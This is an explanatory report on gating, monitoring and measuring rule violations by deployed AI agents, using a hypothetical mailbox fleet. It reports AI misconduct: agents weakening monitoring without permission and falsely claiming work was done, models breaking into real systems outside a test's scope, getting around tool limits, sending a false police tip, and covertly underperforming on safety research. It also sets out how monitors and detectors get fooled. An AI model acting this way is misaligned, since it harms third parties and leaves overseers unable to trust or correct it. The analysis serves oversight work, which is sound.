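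Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a gate in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. The Decoder reports that the classifier is itself a Claude model and that Anthropic hides tool results from it as a precaution against malicious content. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the website gu-log (2026), the gate wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 8 to 30 percent. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the example fleet's gate would block 8,000 harmless actions a day and, if these were spread evenly, interrupt more than half of all runs.

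People who approve each action themselves may catch far fewer dangerous actions than the classifier does. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* reports that 1,053 testers in an Anthropic study caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the classifier caught 89 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites the company's testing as a reason for no longer asking users to approve each action by default.

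### Turning a written policy into a gate

Where a program can check a rule, the gate doesn't need a model at all. But organisations write their rules in prose, and somebody has to turn them into code. NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues tested in simulated customer service, automates this in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns the clauses into candidate rules, using a fixed vocabulary of conditions. It does this five times.
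3. A program checks each candidate against the list of available tools, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules for the gate.

A rule can block a call either while a condition holds or until one does. The second kind is safer because the gate blocks the call if a fact is missing. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't get a payment through by wrongly stating that the user approved it, and each approval covers one change.

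The third pass mostly catches rules that could never work. For example, the language model turned a clause about authenticating customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. In a test without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. NOMOS also replays the finished rules on old transcripts. In a telecom trial, this exposed a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

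A gate can reduce violations simply by stopping work, so the results need to include what the agents still got done. The airline test had 250 runs and the retail test had 456.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
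| Calls the gate refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In retail, the agent made almost as many changes as before with far fewer violations. The small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance. The rise in the share of tasks completed without a violation depends on reading the confirmation rule strictly. Under the more permissive reading, the share rises only from 47.1 to 47.8 percent.

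In the airline test, the agent made only a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks. With the gate, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, made 28 changes in 250 runs instead of 413, and completed 117 tasks instead of 57. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs therefore changed nothing, presumably because refusing was the correct response to many of the requests. Even a gate that blocked every change would score well on such tasks.

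Checking disrupts other kinds of work more. In a simulated office chat, repairing one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. Agents there often have to act on addresses they find in messages, which is also where attackers put their instructions.

More than half of the 40 retail violations that passed the gate broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. A gate misses every violation of a clause it doesn't contain, so this is a systematic fault in the sense of IEC 61508 rather than a random one. An average miss rate wouldn't show it, so the company needs a separate rate for each rule.

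### When a detector can only give a probability

No program can tell with certainty whether a file contains confidential information. A detector can estimate the probability, and a simple gate then compares each estimate with a threshold. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show how this goes wrong. An agent wants to send an outside service some text based on two messages. According to the detector, the first message refers to a confidential client with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.25. Both are below a threshold of 0.5, so the gate allows the call. But the call leaks information if either message is confidential. If the two are independent, the probability of that is

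1 − (0.55 × 0.75) = 0.59

If they are never confidential together, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Either way, the call should have been blocked.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a verifier that tracks such risks through a run. Engineers first test each detector or redaction tool on labelled examples and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its error rate. They also give each tool a rule for how risk passes from its inputs to its output. A copy of a file is as risky as the original, a merged file is confidential if either source is, and a redacted file is confidential if the original was and the redaction failed. Before the agent sends anything out, the verifier calculates the highest probability of a leak consistent with these bounds, allowing for any correlation between the errors. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

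Suppose a file is confidential with probability 0.9, and the agent runs it through a redaction tool that fails 10 percent of the time. The agent then merges the result with a second file that is confidential with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the redacted file is still confidential with probability 0.09, and the merged file with probability 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only on confidential files, and the second file is confidential only when the redaction has worked, so the merged file is confidential with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. The difference is much larger if the agent redacts a file twice with the same tool. A tool that misses a name once will miss it again, so both attempts fail 1 time in 10, whereas independence would imply 1 in 100.

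The exact worst case takes too long to calculate during a run because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so the verifier uses an approximation that tracks facts only in pairs. The resulting estimate is always equal to or higher than the exact worst case.

In tests on recorded runs from two benchmarks, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the verifier blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and at least 98 percent of its blocks were correct. A method that assumed independence missed 30 to 40 percent of these cases on one benchmark and 8 to 21 percent on the other. The verifier took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average. Because the researchers judged blocks by this calculated risk and generated the detectors' error rates at random, the results show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but not how many real leaks the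 verifier would prevent.

The worst-case bound also becomes less useful as runs get longer. If an agent merges 200 files that each have a 0.5 percent chance of being confidential, the chance that at least one is confidential is 63 percent if the files are independent, but the worst-case bound is 100 percent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can rise to 100 percent on long runs, and the gate would then block everything. Agents that write their own scripts pose another problem, because nobody can write a risk rule for a script in advance.

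The verifier also depends on the assumption that attackers cannot change how often the detectors fail, even if they know the policy and the error rates and can influence what the agent reads. The paper suggests that this could hold if the detectors receive only trusted input or are robust to manipulation, but it does not examine the question further. A mailbox agent reads mail from strangers, so its detectors' input is not trusted. An attacker who finds one wording that the detector misses can use it in every message, and the error rate measured on ordinary mail will not predict how often the detector misses those messages.

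### Alarms from step scores

Many developers have a second model score each step of a run for how likely the run is to succeed. If every bad score stopped the run, false alarms would add up over a long run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit false alarms over the whole run.

The method needs a set of completed runs with known outcomes, typically a few hundred. It uses some of them to estimate how much more likely a series of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio plays the same role as the one in Wald's sequential test. For each of the remaining successful runs, the method records the highest ratio reached at any step. It then sets the alarm threshold so that, with high confidence, no more than a chosen share of successful runs will ever cross it. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest ratio, this limit holds however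 often the operator checks the run.

With a limit of 40 percent, the method flagged 78 percent of the failing runs and 31 percent of the successful ones on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Using the raw scores flagged 84 percent of the failing runs, but also 60 percent of the successful ones.

A company would want far fewer false alarms than that. With the paper's settings, a limit of 5 percent requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, a limit of 1 percent requires 765, and a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 10,200. These numbers are manageable for the example fleet, which completes 10,000 runs a day, if somebody can check the outcomes.

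The method doesn't limit how many violations the alarm misses, which is the more important number for a violation target. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can control missed detections instead by swapping the two roles. To limit misses to 1 percent, the company would then need 765 runs that contain a violation. Collecting them would take 76 years at ten serious attempts a year, so the company would have to use runs with planted violations. The experiments covered wrong answers in mathematics and question answering, not broken rules.

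Another limitation is that the method scores each step after its result is known, so an alarm can prevent the next action but not the one that triggered it.

### Safeguards that fail together

If one gate misses too many attempts, the company can add another. Two gates that each miss 1 percent of attempts will together miss 0.01 percent if their misses are independent. If they both miss the same attempts, the combined miss rate stays at 1 percent and the second gate doesn't help.

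Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote the definition in IEC 61508, under which one or more events make two or more separate channels fail at the same time and so bring down the system. The usual model splits each component's failures into two parts. A share β, called the beta factor, has a cause that disables all the components at once, and the rest are independent. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes this as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. Applied to two gates that each miss a share p of attempts, it gives approximately

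joint miss rate = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| Beta factor | Attempts missed by both gates, if each misses 1% | Reduction from adding the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 0.06% | 17-fold |
| 12% | 0.13% | 8-fold |
| 20% | 0.21% | 5-fold |
| 46% | 0.46% | 2-fold |

Even a small beta factor removes most of the benefit, and engineers have tended to assume values that are too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta factors of 11 to 20 percent for valves, detectors and similar equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent.

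AI models that judge actions seem to share far more of their failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran several gates on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1 percent of the time, but this happened 5.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 46 percent. Using a second judge from another company hardly helped. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) also arrives at a beta factor of about 46 percent, based on its finding that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

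Combining a judge with a simple rule-based gate worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of the actions, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and a judge. That is close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent, though there was too little data to establish that they are. On cloud computing tasks, which the rules were not written for, the rules missed 52.9 percent. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt to the gates, and someone who knows the rules can write a command that avoids all of them.

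A gate's miss rate doesn't reliably show how much the gate adds to other checks. When Yang gave the rule-based gate an extra set of cloud rules, its miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Results also depend on how unclear cases are handled. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if those referrals count as catches and 9.8 percent if they don't. If the human reviewers did only as well as the testers in Anthropic's study, they would stop about six of the 47.

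Common causes of failure are harder to detect in better gates, the same problem Butler and Finelli found with very reliable programs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that the correlation between two safeguards is undefined if one of them never fails in the test. If two gates each miss 1 in 1,000 attempts and have a beta factor of 12 percent, there is still a 30 percent chance that a test with 10,000 planted attempts will show no joint miss.

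### Layers that check different things

Layers can also do different jobs instead of backing each other up. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a safe agent needs three layers because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. In their example, a care-home robot must visit three residents. The first layer checks that the plan follows the carer's instructions and the home's rules, such as not disturbing residents who are resting. The second checks current conditions and detects that one room is closed for a clinical procedure. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

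The run is safe only if all three layers do their job. If they succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then whatever the correlation between them,

probability of a safe run ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of three layers works in 99 percent of runs, at least 97 percent of runs are safe. The figure is 97.03 percent if the layers fail independently and 99 percent if they always fail in the same runs. Common causes of failure therefore help here, as clustering does within a run, but they make backup gates less effective. A company that adds a layer has to know whether it does a different job or backs up an existing layer. Three layers with different jobs can't be credited with the reliability of three backups, and such a system can't be more reliable than its weakest layer.

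Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second's in runs where the first succeeded, and by the third's in runs where the first two succeeded. To use it, the company would have to measure those conditional rates, and measure them again whenever it changed the model. Another of the paper's bounds, which adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together, is wrong as printed. If all three layers fail together in 1 percent of runs and no layer fails in any other run, the bound gives a safe share of 100 percent instead of 99.

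### Monitors that report afterwards

A monitor reviews actions without delaying them, so it can take longer and examine more of the run. But it may find a violation only after the action has caused harm. *Misalignment monitoring*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It warns that an action "may already have completed" before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

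How the developer connects to the model also affects what the monitor can do. OpenAI can stop the agent for some types of request but can only send an alert for others, and it does not monitor requests made through its older Chat Completions interface. An alert marked as paused does not confirm that the agent has stopped, so developers have to check their own records. OpenAI advises them to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

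A monitor can therefore help meet a violation target by preventing later violations in a run, but it cannot prevent the first. In the fleet where 1 percent of runs contain all the violations, suppose runs last an hour and the monitor needs a minute to respond. The agent then takes about three more actions before it stops, and the daily total falls from 2,000 violations to about 130, compared with 100 if it stopped immediately. That would be a large improvement for newsletters, but for contracts the target is meant to prevent even the first deletion.

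The company can give the monitor more time by making actions reversible or delaying them. If the mail server keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the monitor has that long to find a deleted contract so that a person can restore it. If the server holds outgoing mail for ten minutes, a monitor that finishes within that time can stop a medical letter before it leaves. The monitor then works as a gate, and the company can test it as one, counting every late review as a miss.

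## Violation rates observed in deployed agents

A monitor's log shows how often agents break rules in real work, where they face tasks and users that test designers did not anticipate. AI developers have published few such records, and the most informative ones cover coding agents.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a monitor that reviews the coding agents its own employees use. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently works towards a hidden goal. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately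 testing the system.

With 10 million runs as a low estimate, 1,000 alerts amount to at most 1 per 10,000 runs. The true violation rate could be lower, because the alerts include tests, or higher, because the monitor may have missed some violations.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations. The others are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, and each has a recall of 90 percent, only 66 percent of violations will reach a person. Operators of such a system therefore need to know the recall of the whole chain, which is lower than that of any single layer.

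### Two percent of public coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found much higher rates in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest came from staff at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works.

The study looked for monitor evasion and overselling. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code into a project's main version without authorisation. In overselling, the agent makes misleading or overconfident statements about its work. For example, one agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

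A language model judged each session against a written rubric. It marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

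The SWE-chat figures correspond to about 95 sessions with severe monitor evasion and 86 with severe overselling. Overselling would not appear in a per-action rate, because the agent misleads the user in a message rather than through a tool call.

### Why the figures differ so much

The rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat is at least 190 times the rate of moderate alerts at OpenAI. Differences in who uses the agents, and for what, probably explain part of the gap. Zhang applied the same rubric to SWE-chat and to Transluce's own sessions, where the rate of 0.0 percent means that the judge found at most one severe case. Even with one case, the upper confidence bound is 0.13 percent, about a fifteenth of the SWE-chat rate. The low rate in Transluce's sessions also makes it unlikely that false alarms explain the SWE-chat figure, unless the SWE-chat sessions are much harder to judge.

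The study doesn't show what protected Transluce's staff. They may give clearer instructions, supervise their agents more closely or use better models. Each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data, so Zhang warns against comparing models.

The two sources also define severity differently. Pushing unreviewed code into production can count as severe in Zhang's study, but OpenAI's highest level would presumably exclude it because it is far from coherent scheming. OpenAI might class it as moderate or lower. The detectors also serve different purposes. Zhang tuned the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it probably misses some, while OpenAI's monitor produces alerts for people to investigate. Finally, a session in which a user gives an agent several tasks has more opportunities for a violation than a single-task run.

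Deliberately difficult conditions can produce much higher violation rates than those in either study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 36 percent), it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

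According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), such tests are unusually likely to cause this behaviour because they favour models that are persistent and creative in getting around obstacles. Agents also often look for other routes when a task is impossible, for instance because its target is offline. The 21 percent figure therefore indicates little about a mailbox agent, but a mailbox agent can also face impossible tasks, such as finding a message the user deleted last year. The company should record how often that happens, because a change in the share of impossible tasks could change the violation rate even if the agent stays the same.

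### From a clean record to a bound

By the rule of three, zero detected events in 10 million runs mean a rate of at most 3 × 10^-7 per run at 95 percent confidence, if the monitor catches every event. If the monitor's recall is one half, the bound doubles to 6 × 10^-7. If its recall is unknown, the record provides no bound.

To convert this to a per-action bound, the company has to divide by the number of actions in a run and multiply by the number of violations in a bad run. The table shows how much the bound changes with these assumptions.

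| Recall | Bound per run | Per action: 200 actions, one violation in a bad run | Per action: 20 actions, one violation | Per action: 200 actions, 20 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 × 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-9 | 1.5 × 10^-8 | 3 × 10^-8 |
| 50% | 6 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-9 | 3 × 10^-8 | 6 × 10^-8 |
| 10% | 3 × 10^-6 | 1.5 × 10^-8 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-7 |

So the same clean record can give bounds that differ by a factor of 200. The company's target for serious attempts behind a gate is 1.4 × 10^-8 per action. Only two of the nine per-action bounds in the table meet it, and both are calculated assuming 200 actions per run, one violation per bad run and a recall of at least one half.

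The bound also requires that runs are independent and that the agents and their work stay the same, but a developer will probably have changed models at least once over five months. The bound covers only the events that the severity level describes, so a record without scheming by coding agents gives no bound on how often mailbox agents delete contracts.

Even in the best case of 3 × 10^-7 per run, the example fleet could have about one severe-harm event in a year of 3.65 million runs.

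### Runs that nobody checked

A monitor can only catch violations in the runs it reviews. When Anthropic investigated break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, it discovered how easily an operator can overlook violations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which the company noticed only in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

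Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The smaller denominator is more useful to a company that wants to know how often a model with internet access breaks into other systems.

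The repeat search is also a small test of recall. If the four incidents were a random sample of all incidents, finding all four would mean a recall of at least 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so this figure is probably too high.

Coverage can also lapse over time. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Runs during such a gap can't be counted as violation-free. Anthropic also acknowledges that before the break-ins came to light, it had reviewed evaluations mostly by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If an operator reviews a random tenth of its runs, its overall recall cannot exceed 10 percent, however good the reviewer is.

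### How operators measure recall

An operator can't directly calculate a monitor's recall, the share of violations it catches, because the total number of violations is unknown. One solution is to compare the monitor's flags with another source of reports. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others that might have escaped notice. If employees had reported 20 violations, flagging all 20 would indicate a recall of at least 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

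This calculation assumes that employees and the monitor detect violations independently, but both probably detect the obvious ones. Suppose half of all violations are obvious and half are hidden, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and a tenth of the hidden ones. If employees report only obvious violations, the comparison will put the monitor's recall at 100 percent when it is actually 55 percent.

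OpenAI also tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where the total number of violations is known. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted violations, its recall for that kind of violation is at least 84 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Recorded incidents are more realistic than invented ones, but someone had to find them first, so they too may be easier to detect than incidents nobody found.

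OpenAI also audits current internal traffic. In principle, an operator can take a random sample of the runs its monitor passed and have people examine them closely. This doesn't require anyone to predict what the violations will look like, but it works only for fairly common ones. Suppose a monitor has caught 1,000 real violations in 10 million runs. To show that it missed at most another 1,000, a recall of at least one half, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 unflagged runs without finding a violation. At ten minutes a run, that would take 5,000 hours. If the monitor had caught only ten violations, they would have to examine 3 million runs to show the same recall.

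Recall also depends on how reviewers handle the flags. When Anthropic screened its training environments for flaws, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If a monitor flags 90 percent of violations and reviewers dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, overall recall is 72 percent, although testing the monitor alone would give 90 percent.

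### The false murder tip

Recall is usually lowest for unexpected behaviour, because testers plant the violations they can think of and write the monitor's instructions with the same violations in mind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives several examples. Models used a link-shortening service to get around limits in a web-fetching tool, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says those found so far had minimal real-world effects.

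In the remaining category, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page mentioned an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

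The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A monitor that checked only for these prohibited actions could easily have let the tip through, and testing it with planted violations of each prohibition would not have revealed this gap.

The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October. Philadelphia's police, whose system had flagged the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A monthly report for July would have listed this run as clean, so violation rates for recent months are provisional, and an operator should revise them when it finds old violations. With a two-month delay, the example fleet would carry out another 600,000 runs before the company learned of the first violation.

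Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of the kinds of violation that its designers expected, but 10 percent of all others. If four in five violations are of an expected kind, the monitor's overall recall is 78 percent. A new model that is better at following explicit rules may commit fewer violations of the expected kinds, so that they make up only half of the total. Overall recall then drops to about 53 percent. The number of flags falls faster than the number of violations, so the operator will overestimate the improvement.

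OpenAI has tried a method that does not need a list of violations. A reasoning model reads conversations and looks for subtle signs in the user's reactions that the AI has done something wrong, even if the user hasn't realised it. This could help catch an email agent's mistakes, since a user who asks where a message has gone may be reacting to a wrong deletion. But the method can't detect a violation if the user doesn't react to it, for example if the agent sends a medical letter to a stranger and the user doesn't notice.

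Deliberately poor work by an agent is also difficult to detect. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly underperformed on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

### Words instead of rates in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an evaluation of the company's offline monitoring, but states its main claims about misalignment in words rather than as violation rates. For example, it says that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown, and that if they do, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

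Readers can interpret such words differently. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards don't contain is 2 percent. If they mean 1 percent and 80 percent, it is 0.2 percent. According to the security blogger's commentary, the report also raised its rating of the overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but a reader can't tell whether that means twice the risk or ten times.

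However, violation rates alone could not support these claims, which also depend on the model's capabilities and training. A model with a clean record might still behave differently in situations it has not yet encountered. But where Anthropic relies on its monitoring to limit the harm, readers could better assess the claim if they knew how many runs the monitoring covered and how much it would have caught.

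METR's review of this part of the report does not fill that gap. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not recount violations in its logs. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

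### Withdrawing permissions when the count is too high

Developers have already withdrawn permissions after problems in operation. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like the false tip. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a popular internal system that OpenAI took down for further testing. These decisions responded to particular problems, and no AI developer appears to have published a rule that sets in advance how many violations will lead to a withdrawal.

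The mailbox company could base such a rule on the sequential test it used before deployment, with a bad rate of ten serious attempts a year and a good rate of one. The company would keep a running score that starts at 1. Each attempt multiplies the score by 10, and each day divides it by 1.025, but the score never falls below 1. The agents lose permission to delete messages when the score reaches 19, and two attempts within 67 days are enough to reach it.

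The lower limit of 1 on the score keeps a long period without attempts from delaying a later withdrawal. Without it, a year with no attempts would reduce the score to about 1/8,000, and it would then take six attempts in quick succession to trigger the withdrawal. That would be dangerous if the agents had just switched to a worse model.

| Serious attempts per year | Average time until the agents lose the permission |
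|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 years |
| 10 | about 80 days |
| 100 | about a week |

Good agents will therefore occasionally lose the permission by chance. The company can reduce these mistakes by raising the threshold, but it will then take longer to stop bad agents. Low recall also slows the rule down. If the company notices only half of the attempts, agents that make ten a year will keep the permission for about six months on average instead of 80 days. The gate's log is a good basis for the count because it records every attempt the gate blocks.

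If the company can't tolerate a harm happening twice, it should act on the first event. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a model's first attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company could do the same whenever an agent tries to delete a contract. It could also apply the running score to the whole fleet.

The company should restrict only the actions involved in the violation. If agents delete the wrong messages, they should lose permission to delete, but they can still read and archive mail, and users can do the deleting. If agents leak letters, the company should require approval for every outgoing message. The restriction has to apply to all agents that use the same model and instructions, because they have the same faults.

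Attaching consequences to the violation count creates an incentive to keep it low. Employees who need the agents may dismiss doubtful flags, so someone who doesn't depend on the agents' output should make the final decision on each flag. Developers may also be tempted to train the agents until the monitor stops raising alerts, which can teach the agents to avoid detection rather than stop committing violations. When Anthropic introduced a similar classifier in its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid creating this incentive.

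The company has to find out why the attempts occurred before it restores the permission. thezvi warns that developers who keep patching individual problems without solving the underlying one are heading for disaster. After a fix, the company should treat the agents as a new version. It could let them propose deletions for a person to approve, and count the proposals that would have broken the rule.

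## Where probabilistic targets break down

The faults that all the mailbox company's agents share are also the basis of the oldest objection to failure rates for software.

### One fault in every copy

Copies of a model can fail together, unlike worn relays, which mostly fail one at a time. Suppose a new electronic-signature service starts sending contracts in a layout that the agents mistake for advertising. On launch day, 300 of the example fleet's 10,000 mailboxes receive such a contract, and all 300 agents try to delete it. The company's limit is ten serious attempts a year, so the fleet uses up 30 years' allowance in a day.

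The 110-day test would probably not reveal this weakness. If a day like this comes about once a year, the fleet makes 300 attempts a year on average, 30 times the limit. If the attempts were independent, about 90 of them would fall within the test, and the fleet would have practically no chance of passing. But because they all happen on the same day, it has a 74 percent chance of passing. In effect, the company is testing how often the world changes in a way that its agents can't handle, and a few months contain few such changes, however many runs the fleet completes.

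Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, makes the objection for software in general. Since all software faults are systematic and testing takes too long, Redmill concludes that measurement cannot support a SIL claim for complex software. Good development methods do not necessarily produce the required failure rate either. Redmill repeats a warning from the engineers Hamilton and Rees against the tempting argument that a system has the SIL it needs because its developers followed the process for that SIL.

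AI developers can make the same mistake with their own processes. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers removing those tasks a mistake.

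A deterministic fault can have a trigger that is not deterministic, and this is the best reply to Redmill. If 1 mailbox in 100 million contains a message that the agents always mishandle, the failure rate is 1 in 100 million runs. The IEC 61508 definition of safety integrity, which Redmill quotes, allows for this because it refers to the likelihood of correct performance "under all the stated conditions". Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea that probabilities cannot apply to design faults. Redmill's strongest point is therefore that the rate is hard to demonstrate in practice. Redmill does not propose abandoning SILs.

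This reply makes the rate depend heavily on how often the conditions occur, as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show. The break-ins involved four models and seven runs, all in tests connected to the internet by mistake. Four of the runs were repeats of one test with Claude Opus 4.7, and all four attacked the same real company, whose name was almost identical to the fictional target's.

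Such runs were extremely rare in the transcripts Anthropic searched. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, with a hacking task that the model could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates are probably too high, because the automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. Even so, the tiny overall rate gives almost no information about what the models do when those conditions occur.

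Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, the company had found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool results from its incident one at a time, they attributed 79 percent of them to real systems. During the incident, the model's own reasoning clearly recognized that the systems were real for about 1 percent of its actions.

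A shared fault does help the operator in one way, because the first violations reveal what the other copies will do. If the 300 attempts to delete contracts were spread evenly over the day, the second would come within about ten minutes, and the whole fleet would then lose the permission under the company's running score. The company has to notice the attempts, though, and its monitor may share the agents' misunderstanding. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

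Testing a new model in 1 percent of the mailboxes first would also limit the damage from a shared fault, but only if the fault shows up during the trial. It would not help if the signature service launched a month later.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

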